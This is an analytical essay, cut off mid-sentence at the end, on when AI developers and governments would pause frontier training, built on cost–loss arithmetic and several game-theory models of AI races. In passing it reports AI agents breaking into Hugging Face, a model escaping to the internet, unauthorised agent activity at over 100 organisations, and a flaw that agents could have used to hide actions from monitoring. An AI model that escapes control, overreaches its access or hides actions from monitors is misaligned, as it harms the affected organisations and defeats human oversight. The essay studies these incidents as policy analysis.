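Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. On the morning of 30 November, when Amodei published his essay, they rose about 7%, and they closed up 15.9% at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. The rise doesn't by itself show that investors thought the delay cost nothing, or that they liked it.

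But MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. The delay was also already public, because the prospectus had disclosed it five weeks earlier. Anyone who bought shares at the listing could have known about it.

Investors who did react to the essay may have welcomed lower spending. According to vg.hu's Hungarian market report *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), only 27% of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, which suggests that a slower pace could improve profits. The saving would be limited, because Anthropic has committed to hundreds of billions of dollars of cloud computing and can't cancel most of it. The cost of a six-week delay, which on the rough estimate below might be 1% of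 the company's value, is also hard to detect in the price of a newly listed share that can move 15.9% in a day.

### Short pauses are cheap, unless customers leave

The simplest explanation for the pauses is that they cost little. A pause costs a company money even if no rival gains from it, because investors value later profits less. Suppose that investors want a return of 10% a year and that a pause delays all of a $1 trillion company's future profits. An 11-day delay costs the company about 0.3% of its value, or $3 billion. A six-week delay costs about 1.2%, or $12 billion, and a four-month delay about 3.3%, or $33 billion. If the company would lose its whole $1 trillion in a catastrophe, those percentages are also its pause thresholds, all below 5%.

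These figures probably overstate the cost of the delays, since both companies kept selling their existing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and two more models in November. Its models also kept improving quickly despite the delays. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent several weeks inside the company and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). A company that worked twice as fast as the year before but lost six full weeks would still make almost 1.8 times as much progress.

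The calculation leaves out business lost to rivals, which could be much larger. Customers seem to switch quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which thezvi considered disappointing and attributed partly to a strong rival model from OpenAI and dissatisfaction with some of Anthropic's own. If a slightly worse model can slow growth, a slightly later one might too. This is probably what OpenAI meant by competitive cost. Neither company appears to have published an estimate of it, and saying that a pause was expensive also makes a company look good.

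Shortening a pause lowers a developer's threshold for stopping but doesn't bring it into line with society's, because society also loses less from a shorter pause and its threshold falls too. A developer that stops for 11 days when the evidence is alarming could still be far too slow to stop for a year.

### Incidents, consciences and publicity

Low cost explains why a company could afford to pause, but not why it paused when it did. OpenAI stopped work soon after the break-in at Hugging Face, and again when a model reached the internet in September. After the second escape, a third must have looked likely, and it would have been expensive. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might complain or sue.

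OpenAI has also made commitments to state Attorneys General, who supervise its duties as a company controlled by a charity. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with those duties, argues that the commitments cover decisions such as how soon to resume training after an incident. A pause may therefore have been the cheapest way for OpenAI to limit legal and reputational damage, whatever it believed about catastrophe. The company disputes that this was the whole reason, and in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) it described the August measures as part of a broader tightening of standards as models became more capable.

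Incidents don't explain the Mythos delay or the November one as easily. Perhaps the people in charge count losses that do not appear in the accounts, including their own lives and those of their families. Anthropic's founders have the power to act on such losses. Together they hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so they could accept a financial loss that other shareholders would refuse. Employees may matter as much. In the example in the previous section, an employee's threshold was about one-eleventh of the company's. More than 1,300 people working at AI laboratories signed a statement calling for a slower pace, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*, and OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer that ignored its employees' concerns would risk losing them to rivals.

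That last point also gives a pause some commercial value. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He thinks the same effect sometimes works with customers and the press. He presents this as a way to raise standards across the industry, and it may well do so. It also means a company recovers part of the cost of a public pause. If it recovered more than the full cost, it would gain by pausing even if it thought there was no danger.

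The critic at techtrenches.dev goes further, arguing that Anthropic's warnings about AI have tended to coincide with product launches and fundraising. The delay was a risk factor before the shares were listed and a sign of safety leadership afterwards. He admits that he can't prove anyone planned the timing. But the publicity did not match the size of the sacrifice. Four months without Mythos got a post on X months later, while six weeks without pretraining got a long essay and worldwide coverage. Publicity looks like a good explanation for how Anthropic announced the November delay, but a weaker one for the delay itself, which it had already disclosed in a document few members of the public would read.

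### Can outsiders tell whether a pause happened?

techtrenches.dev mainly objects that outsiders can't verify Anthropic's account of the delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original plan to start pretraining in November, and outsiders are unlikely to see when it starts. Anthropic also decides when its own security is good enough to proceed. A training run could slip for ordinary reasons, such as late computer chips, and a company could then describe the delay as caution. The critic accepts that something was probably postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. He makes the same complaint about the 14-day wait, since Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt, and what counts as capabilities work, which is not.

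Amodei partly agrees. He writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he argues for legislation on that basis. To address the problem in practice, Anthropic says it has begun letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI has promised similar access. It has also decided to publish a measure of its models' progress over time, even though the figures are commercially sensitive. This could let outsiders see a real slowdown.

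In a critical reading of Amodei's essay, thezvi says that neither company has so far given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders have better grounds to believe that OpenAI's pauses happened than that they achieved their purpose, since a company has little reason to invent a pause that draws attention to its own failures.

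### What a pause reveals about a threshold

A developer pauses when it expects to lose more by carrying on than by stopping for that length of time. OpenAI was training its most capable models on 19 September and stopped soon after the escape on the 20th. The escape must have raised its estimate of the danger above its threshold for a short pause, and the repairs must have brought the estimate back down by 1 October. So the company responds to evidence. But it was probably responding to the danger of another break-in, which is far more likely than a catastrophe and far less harmful. Its threshold for pausing to prevent a catastrophe could be quite different.

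A company's level of worry is hard to infer from how long it pauses. Take two developers, each worth $1 trillion and each counting only its own money. One puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and the other at 50%. On the figures above, both would accept a six-week delay that prevented the catastrophe, because it would cost only 1.2% of their value. Both would refuse to stop for good, because that would cost nearly all of it. An outsider could not tell them apart by these decisions.

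Anthropic's conduct fits either of them. Amodei has delayed a model by six weeks, but he calls stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives other reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but that promise depends on a probability that outsiders can't observe.

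Pauses of intermediate length would be more informative. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%. If the company's leaders shared that view, and a pause would remove the whole danger, it would be worth giving up a tenth of the company's value for one. At a 10% annual return, a delay of about a year would cost that much if no customers left. Actual delays have lasted weeks or a few months. The leaders may think the danger is smaller than Hubinger does, expect to lose a lot to rivals, or doubt that pausing alone would make the world much safer. The February policy suggests that the last two reasons matter, because it ends Anthropic's obligation to wait once its lead runs out, however great the danger is by then.

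## Does competition push the threshold higher still?

Rivals raise a developer's pause threshold in two ways. They take its customers while it pauses, a cost that the 5% threshold in the running example already includes. They also keep building dangerous systems, so a developer that pauses alone prevents only part of the danger, which raises its threshold further. Economists have modelled whether developers could avoid this problem by pausing together, and their answers conflict.

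### Pausing alone and pausing together

The threshold for a pause that removes only a fraction r of the risk is C/(r × L). Suppose two developers like the one in the example each stand to lose $50 billion by pausing and $1 trillion in a catastrophe, and each accounts for half of the danger. If one pauses alone, r is one half and its threshold rises from 5% to 10%. With ten equally dangerous developers, r is a tenth and the threshold is 50%. Once r falls below 5%, the threshold passes 100%. The developer should then carry on even if a catastrophe is otherwise certain, because a pause would cost it $50 billion and save it less than that on average.

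Society's threshold rises in the same proportion, but with r at 5% it is still only 2%.

The two developers could instead pause together. Neither would lose business to the other, so the pause would cost each $10 billion rather than $50 billion, and it would remove the whole danger. Both would gain if the chance of catastrophe were above 1%. The table shows one developer's average result when that chance is 3%, counting only its own money.

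| | Rival pauses | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | Loses $10 billion | Loses $65 billion |
| Developer carries on | Gains $25 billion | Loses $30 billion |

A developer that carries on while its rival pauses gains $40 billion of business and runs a 1.5% risk of losing $1 trillion, which leaves it $25 billion ahead on average. Carrying on is better by $35 billion whatever the rival does. Both therefore carry on and lose an average of $30 billion each, although a joint pause would have cost them only $10 billion each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in this example it exists at every probability of the loss between 1% and 10%, so the danger must be ten times as high to justify a pause by a developer deciding alone as by two deciding together.

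The table leaves out how rivals might respond to a pause. A rival might slow down too, which would raise r and reduce the business lost. It might instead spend its new revenue on going faster, which would lower r. If the rival is much less careful than the developer that paused, r could be negative, meaning the pause would make a catastrophe more likely.

### Giving up safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of how much safety competing teams would give up to win an AI race. Each team has a random ability between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for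 everyone. The model also includes enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where a team is as happy with a rival's success as with its own, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety slightly improves its chance of winning, and winning is worth s × e to it. The reduction also makes a disaster more likely, but only if that team wins, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. The two effects balance at

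s = μ/(e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ at 1, two teams with maximum enmity choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five such teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, they choose complete safety and the risk disappears.

Each team expects the others to take the same precautions, so a disaster is equally likely whoever wins. The risk of disaster therefore doesn't affect the value of winning. It restrains the teams only because the winner's precautions affect how likely a disaster is.

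### Why a bigger disaster may not slow a race

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) removes that remaining restraint. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work that people do. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe, and the first player to deploy gains a prize worth V. Otherwise a disaster occurs and each player loses D, including the one that waited. Tan assumes that the player that waited gets roughly nothing even when the system is safe.

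Suppose that I is 1, π is 0.8, D is 10 and the prize is worth 3.

| | System is safe (80%) | Disaster (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player deploys first | 2 | −11 | −0.6 |
| Player waits and rival deploys | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The player that deploys first loses 0.6 on average, so deployment is a bad investment. But a player that expects its rival to deploy would lose 2 on average by waiting, so it goes first. The disaster (a 20% chance of losing 10) contributes −2 to both averages, so the difference between them is πV − I, the expected prize minus the cost of deployment. If the disaster were ten times worse, the averages would be −18.6 and −20, and going first would still be better by 1.4.

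Tan compares three break-even values for the prize. A player that fears its rival will deploy does so itself once the prize is worth more than

I/π = 1/0.8 = 1.25

A player with no rival would count its own loss in a disaster and wait until the prize was worth

(I + (1 − π)D)/π = (1 + 2)/0.8 = 3.75

A planner who cared about both players would count the disaster twice and wait until it was worth

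(I + 2(1 − π)D)/π = (1 + 4)/0.8 = 6.25

Tan calls the range between 1.25 and 3.75 the "suicide region", because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. A worse disaster widens the region. If D rises to 20, the upper end moves to 6.25 and the lower end stays at 1.25.

With a prize of 3, the planner should pause if the chance of disaster is above 8.7%, a player with no rival if it is above 15.4%, and a player that expects to be beaten only if it is above 66.7%. Raising D to 1,000 would lower the first two thresholds to about 0.1% and 0.2% but leave the third unchanged.

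Both players do best in the last row of the table, where neither deploys, but Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that each player expects its rival to press ahead. This assumption has some justification. If both players expect the prize to grow past 3.75, each will want to deploy at that point, and each would rather deploy slightly earlier than be beaten. The same reasoning applies to each earlier date, back to the point where the prize is worth only 1.25. If the prize were never going to reach 3.75, this reasoning would have no starting point, and two players who trusted each other could wait indefinitely.

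*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a different model and also finds that firms can race at a loss. When the market is above a critical size, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, whereas in smaller markets the expected value is positive. This makes the result seem less like an accident of Tan's assumptions, although racing at a loss depends on market size.

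### The developer that thinks it is safer

Tan's model assumes that the players are equally safe. A player that believes it is safer than its rival has an extra reason to go first, because that would lower everyone's chance of disaster. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and calculates it as D times the difference between the two players' chances of deploying safely. Suppose a player gives itself an 80% chance and its rival 70%. With D at 10, the premium is 1, which cancels the whole cost of deployment, so the player would go first even if the prize were worth nothing.

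In the cost–loss rule, this player has a negative r because it thinks pausing would increase the danger, so the worse it expects a disaster to be, the faster it goes. Tan attributes this reasoning to the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have each justified building powerful AI partly by the need to keep less trustworthy developers from getting there first. They can't all be the safest, and a developer that overestimates its own safety will also overestimate how much good it does by racing.

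### Two ways to close the region

Tan suggests two changes to the players' incentives. The first is a private liability that only the deployer pays, so it doesn't cancel out. In the example, a liability of 2D, or 20, makes the deployer wait until the prize reaches the planner's value of 6.25. The liability has to equal both players' losses, including the deployer's own, because the race has led the deployer to ignore even those.

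A court could not collect this money after a global disaster, so Tan proposes that the player deposit it in advance and forfeit the deposit if the player deploys without independent safety certification. He acknowledges that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. Smaller deposits would still narrow the region and would be more useful against disasters that people survive.

His arithmetic doesn't quite fit this proposal. Under his formula, the deployer pays only if a disaster happens, whereas under the proposal, anyone who deploys without certification loses the deposit whether or not one does. A certain loss of 4 would deter the player in the example as much as a 20% chance of losing 20, so the deposit could be a fifth as large. The planner also counts only the two players. If they are companies, the calculation leaves out most of the people who would suffer, and a sufficient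 liability would be far more than 2D.

The second change is to share the prize. If the player that waits receives a share S of the value of a safe system, it has less to fear from coming second. The share that brings the race into line with the planner is

S = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D) = 2/5

If the loser gets 40% of the prize, the players wait until the prize is worth 6.25. The required share rises towards one half as the disaster gets worse, and at one half going first has no advantage. Tan regards the two measures as complements. Liability alone might fail because a player could accept a large fine in exchange for total dominance.

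### When restraint depends on the other side

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a result between Tan's and the more hopeful ones. The paper, from the policy research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. The argument fits companies too. The first to reach AGI gains A and the other gains B. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x, less than one half, of coming first. If either country accelerates, both face an expected loss c from the extra risk.

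Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%. If the rival keeps to the normal pace, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%. That is worth a quarter of the difference between 100 and 20, or 20. But accelerating also creates the cost c, so a country should do it only if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

When c is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. When c is 30, neither country gains by accelerating first, so mutual restraint is stable.

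If the rival accelerates, however, c arises whatever the country does. It cancels, as in Tan's model, and the country should accelerate too. When c is 30, there are therefore two stable outcomes. Each country does what it expects the other to do, so either both hold back or both accelerate. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. In the cost–loss rule, r is 1 when the rival holds back and 0 when it accelerates. Tan assumes that the rival will accelerate, so r is always 0 in his model.

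The two papers therefore disagree more about how one player should expect the other to act than about the arithmetic. Tan says the difference is one of timing, because Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins and he models a race already in progress.

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose again in each round until AGI arrives. A country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if its rival accelerates once. This threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, the normal pace brings good returns in the meantime, and the advantage of coming first is modest. It also requires that each side can detect cheating.

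In the model, one accelerating country is as dangerous as two. The RAND researchers acknowledge that the result could change if a second accelerating country added to the danger. Slowing down would then have some value even if the rival was racing, and r would lie between 0 and 1.

### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), economists at MIT and Columbia University, examine whether companies could slow down without being forced to, a question Amodei raised in September. They model two firms that can each choose any speed at any moment, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents what alignment research and institutions can handle, also advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1.

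The danger depends only on the more capable firm's capability. There is no risk while that capability is at or below the safety threshold. Above the threshold, each year carries a chance of disaster, called the hazard, which may grow as capability rises further. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then, a firm's profit grows at a rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at a rate β when its rival's does. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms profit from advancing together. If both race, their profits grow at α − β a year. If both advance only as fast as safety research, their profits grow at g(α − β) a year and there is no risk.

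The comparison is simplest when the hazard is a constant h above the threshold. Investors value a steadily growing profit at its current level divided by the difference between their discount rate, d, and the growth rate. A constant yearly chance of losing everything has the same effect as a higher discount rate. For each dollar of current yearly profit, a firm is therefore worth

1/(d − g(α − β)) if both pace

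1/(d + h − (α − β)) if both race

Pacing is worth more if the first denominator is smaller, which is true when

h > (1 − g)(α − β)

If safety research moves at half the speed of a race (g = 0.5) and α − β is 0.04, pacing is better for both firms when the hazard is above 2% a year. With a discount rate of 10%, a firm that paces is worth 12.5 times its current yearly profit. A firm that races is worth about 14.3 times its profit at a hazard of 1%, 12.5 times at 2%, and about 11.1 times at 3%.

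This is a version of the cost–loss rule. Pacing lowers each firm's growth by two percentage points a year, and a disaster would leave it with nothing, so the threshold is a 2% chance of disaster a year, or about 18% over ten years. If the yearly hazard is below 2%, the two firms would choose to race even if they could sign a binding agreement to pace. Fudenberg and Koh note that their firms count only their own lost profits, and that pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted any losses to society.

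### One threshold for two firms, another for one

A firm that slows down while its rival races loses more growth than it would if both slowed down. Its own slower progress reduces its growth by (1 − g)α, and it gains nothing from a slower rival. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, the firm loses 5% a year by slowing down alone, compared with 2% when both slow down. The extra three points are business lost to the rival. The losses from slowing down alone and together are also the boundaries between the model's three outcomes.

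| Yearly hazard above the safety threshold | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Racing only |
| From 2% to 5% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 5% | Pacing, but not racing in all circumstances |

Below 2%, a firm can do better by racing than by pacing forever, whatever its rival does. Between 2% and 5%, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither should unless it expects the other to pace too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leading firm that waits for a rival to catch up and then has to race anyway earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. That 1.5% difference is enough to make it refuse to slow down.

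Above 5%, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing. Only the most capable model creates danger, so a leader that stays at the safety threshold removes all the risk until its rival catches up. A firm level with or behind its rival can't remove any risk by slowing down alone. In this model, r is 1 for the leader and 0 for everyone else.

If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace h with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable, and the same two boundaries apply. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries because the firms give up less growth by pacing. In the example, the boundaries fall to 0.4% and 1% when g is 0.9.

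Starting late makes restraint harder. If capability is already above the safety threshold, existing models remain dangerous during a pause, and the firms have to wait for safety research to catch up. In the example, with a hazard of 3%, two equal firms would pause if the wait was shorter than about two years and seven months, and race if it was longer. At a hazard of 2.1%, they would pause only if the wait was shorter than four months. A company that intends to pause when the evidence is clearer may find that the pause needed by then is too long to be worth it.

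The model assumes that both firms know where the safety threshold is, which is unrealistic. Companies disagree about what current safety methods can handle, and a company that wants to continue has a motive to place the threshold high. The model also takes the speed of safety research as given. Anthropic moved engineers from capabilities to safety during its delay, and if that speeds up safety research, it should also make pacing more attractive to its rivals.

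### What rivals can see

Firms can sustain pacing only if each would notice when the other stopped. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model by keeping new capabilities hidden until a firm deploys them after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly races during that time builds a lead before its rival can respond. Longer delays therefore make cheating more profitable and pacing harder to sustain. If the danger never reaches the higher boundary, pacing can be sustained only up to some maximum delay.

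With the figures above, that delay is almost five years at a hazard of 3% and about five months at 2.1%. So a secret lead of a few months, the usual gap between American companies, would break up pacing only when the danger was barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. The figures are illustrative. Only the formula comes from Fudenberg and Koh, who suggest that evaluators working inside companies could shorten or eliminate the delay.

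In this extension, hidden models do no harm until a company deploys them, but models still in testing carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. If internal models are dangerous, secrecy is worse than the calculation implies, because a company could create risk for everyone before anyone else knew it was racing.

Visibility matters even more if a firm can't resume work after stopping. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this case in *Racing to Ruin*. When each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, and both know that both are rational, they don't race forever. When information about rivals is very unreliable, a firm that stops can't expect its rival to notice in time and follow. Both may then keep racing, which eventually makes disaster certain. If each firm is moderately confident that the other is rational, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both stable outcomes.

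Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite effect. In their model with two teams, maximum enmity and μ at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when nobody knows anyone's ability. It rises to 67% when teams know their own abilities, whether or not they also know their rivals'. A team that learns that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, takes more risks. Each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to the others' choices, so teams with more information have reasons to take risks but no way to reward restraint.

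The difference suggests that what companies learn about one another matters. Knowing that a rival has slowed down supports pacing, but a company that knows only that a rival is close may sprint. Tan expects monitoring to have both effects. If it shows that a rival is far behind, the leader can take its time, but if it shows that a rival is about to deploy, the other player may rush out an unsafe system first.

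A company can also make its restraint visible by binding itself in public. Competitors should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, according to *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a UChicago News account of the paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. This gives a lone pause a larger r than the company's share of the danger would suggest. A company that kept the right to end its pause whenever a rival caught up would get less of this benefit, because rivals could end the pause by racing.

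### Why the models disagree

| Model | Who gets the prize | Can a player respond to its rival? | When does the danger lead to restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner, though others may value its success | No, each team chooses its safety level once | When there is little enmity or ability matters more than risk-taking |
| Tan | Almost entirely the winner | No, the first deployment ends the race | Never, without liability or a shared prize |
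| Abraham and colleagues | Both, but the first gets more | Only in the version with several rounds | When the expected cost is high and each trusts the other |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Both, depending on their capabilities | Yes, at any time | When the hazard is high enough |

Tan's disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh comes mostly from three assumptions. In Tan's model, the loser gets almost nothing, so falling behind briefly is as bad as losing permanently. Fudenberg and Koh's firms always earn something, and a firm that slows down for a month loses a month's progress. Deployment in Tan's model can't be undone, whereas development in Fudenberg and Koh's can stop and start again. Finally, when a rival deploys in Tan's model, the race is over and the other firm can't retaliate. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival that speeds up by racing as well, and this threat makes cheating less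 attractive.

On all three points, the AI industry of 2026 looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model. Anthropic kept its place in the market despite the Mythos delay, and its growth slowed after OpenAI released a strong model, as we would expect if customers respond to relative capability. Both companies resumed work after pausing. Their overlapping slowdowns in the summer aren't good evidence that either was responding to the other's restraint, because similar incidents had given each its own reason to stop.

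That model has only two firms, but the real industry has several. If OpenAI and Anthropic paced each other, Google or a Chinese developer could catch up, and pacing would then last only if that developer joined them. Tan argues that his cancellation result holds for any number of players.

Competition can lead firms to deploy too early or too late. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms deploy too early when going first brings an advantage, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also wait too long, to let its rivals experiment first and learn from their results. Its pause threshold would then be lower than if it had no competitors. This seems more likely for companies that build products on AI models than for frontier developers, which have so far treated a lead of a few months as valuable.

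Tan's assumptions would become more realistic if recursive self-improvement gave the leading developer a permanent lead. Most of the prize would then go to one company, and its rivals would have no time to respond. A developer's threshold for pausing alone could therefore rise sharply at the same time as the danger.

Expecting such a final stage might also undermine cooperation before it arrives. Abraham and colleagues note that if two players in a prisoner's dilemma know which round is the last, both will accelerate in it. Neither then has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. Cooperation can survive if the players don't know when the game will end and value the future enough. Developers who pace each other would therefore be relying partly on not knowing when the decisive breakthrough will happen. If they all came to expect it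 on roughly the same date, they would have less reason to wait.

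## How do governments weigh a pause against rivalry with other states?

A government can order every developer in its country to stop at the same time, so that none loses customers to a domestic rival. Foreign developers can still carry on, so the government must also weigh the risk of falling behind a country that does not pause. Whether that risk justifies continuing development depends largely on what the other country would do.

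### What a government counts

When one American company pauses and another takes its customers, the country keeps the jobs and most of the tax revenue. A government can therefore ignore much of the business that the pausing company loses, unless the customers switch to foreign companies. But it has to count losses that a company leaves out, such as slower growth in the industries that would have used better AI and any reduction in military advantage.

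A government also counts its citizens' deaths as losses. American agencies value a life at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules. At $10 million each, a loss of $300 trillion corresponds to 30 million deaths, a little under a tenth of the American population. In the running example, a catastrophe would cost the world $1,000 trillion. Suppose that one country would bear $300 trillion of that and, because most of the leading developers are based there, half of the $1 trillion cost of a pause.

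| | Pause cost | Catastrophic loss | Pause threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole world | $1 trillion | $1,000 trillion | 0.1% |
| Country with the AI industry | $0.5 trillion | $300 trillion | 0.17% |
| All other countries | $0.5 trillion | $700 trillion | 0.07% |
| One developer | $0.05 trillion | $1 trillion | 5% |

The government ignores 70% of the loss but only half of the cost, so it would pause somewhat later than would be best for the world as a whole. This gap is small compared with the developer's. On these figures, a government that followed the simple rule would stop its companies at one-thirtieth of the probability at which they would stop themselves.

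### Adding the danger of falling behind

Let R be what a country would lose if a rival gained a lasting military and economic advantage over it, and let q be the amount by which a pause raises the chance of that. A pause then costs C for certain and a further q × R on average. Carrying on costs p × L on average, so the government should pause when

pL > C + qR

which gives a threshold of

p > (C + qR)/L

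If q is 2% and R is $100 trillion, the rivalry adds $2 trillion to the $0.5 trillion that a pause already costs, and the threshold rises from 0.17% to 0.83%. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.5%, carrying on costs $1.5 trillion on average. The government would therefore pause if there were no rivalry, but with the rivalry a pause costs $2.5 trillion, so it would carry on.

These figures are invented too, and nobody can measure q or R. Changing them moves the threshold a long way:

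| Added chance of falling behind (q) | Loss from falling behind (R) | Pause threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0.17% |
| 1% | $100 trillion | 0.5% |
| 2% | $100 trillion | 0.83% |
| 10% | $100 trillion | 3.5% |
| 2% | $300 trillion | 2.17% |

In the last row, the government thinks domination by a rival would be as bad as the catastrophe itself, so R equals L and the threshold is C/L plus q. Since C/L is tiny, the government is in effect comparing the chance of catastrophe if it carries on with the added chance of defeat if it stops.

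Some of R is a transfer. When one country loses markets and influence to another, the world as a whole loses little, just as society loses little when customers move between companies. People who fear a rival's victory usually reply that the rival would use its power badly, so the rest of the world would lose too. If so, a planner acting for everyone should also count part of R, and the social threshold is higher than 0.1%.

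### How much does the rivalry justify?

On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, shares the concern about rival states but still wants to slow down.

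The same formula fits both positions, because q depends on how long the pause lasts. A country that is a year ahead and stops for six weeks keeps most of its lead, so its q is close to zero and its threshold is close to 0.17%. If it stops for two years while its rival carries on, it will probably lose the lead. Rivalry is therefore a much better argument against a long pause than a short one. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that companies could gain that time by coordinating, without giving up the American lead.

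The size of the US lead is disputed. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own advanced chips, which would make q small for all but the longest pauses. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the United States was ahead but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

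A pause gives the rival an advantage only if the rival keeps going and succeeds. A q of 2% could mean a 50% chance that the rival ignores the pause and a 4% chance that, if it does, it uses the opportunity to gain a lasting advantage. If the rival would stop too, q is zero, no matter how much the country fears defeat.

An AI system that escaped human control in China would threaten China at least as much as anyone else, so the Chinese government should have a low threshold for pausing too. Suppose two countries have the same figures as above and each accounts for half of the danger. Each country's threshold for pausing alone then doubles, from 0.83% to 1.67%, but its threshold for a joint pause is only 0.17%, because neither falls behind the other. At probabilities between 0.17% and 1.67%, the two countries face the same prisoner's dilemma as the companies.

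The shared danger helps only if the rival believes in it. If the Chinese government thought the risk was imaginary, it would keep developing AI, and an American pause would leave half of the danger in place. American officials therefore learn more about q from what Chinese leaders believe about loss of control than from how much they want to win.

PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* accepts most of this reasoning, although the group campaigns for a pause. It warns that if one country stops, a less cooperative one may build AGI first. It proposes an international treaty enforced by economic sanctions and, in extreme cases, military intervention. PauseAI thinks monitoring is feasible because the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control the supply of the specialised chips, and because large training centres are hard to hide. It also disputes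 the common assumption that China would refuse.

A treaty would affect the two sides differently, however. If both countries froze training where they stood, the one behind would stay behind, and its government might see the agreement itself as a defeat. A ceiling on capability that both could reach would let the follower catch up, but the leader would dislike losing its advantage. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap" (Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026)). American limits on chip exports lower q by slowing China down, but they also give Chinese leaders a reason to doubt that an American offer to pause is about safety.

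### Deterrence instead of a treaty

Governments might restrain each other without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, describes a situation called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because the other would destroy it in return. In the AI version, each major power can sabotage a rival's project, for instance with a cyberattack, if it considers the project destabilising. Because every side expects this, none gains much by racing for dominance.

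Two terms of the formula change as a result. A rival whose project others can sabotage is less likely to succeed, so q falls for the country that pauses. A country that carries on must also expect attacks on its own project, which adds a cost, M, to that side:

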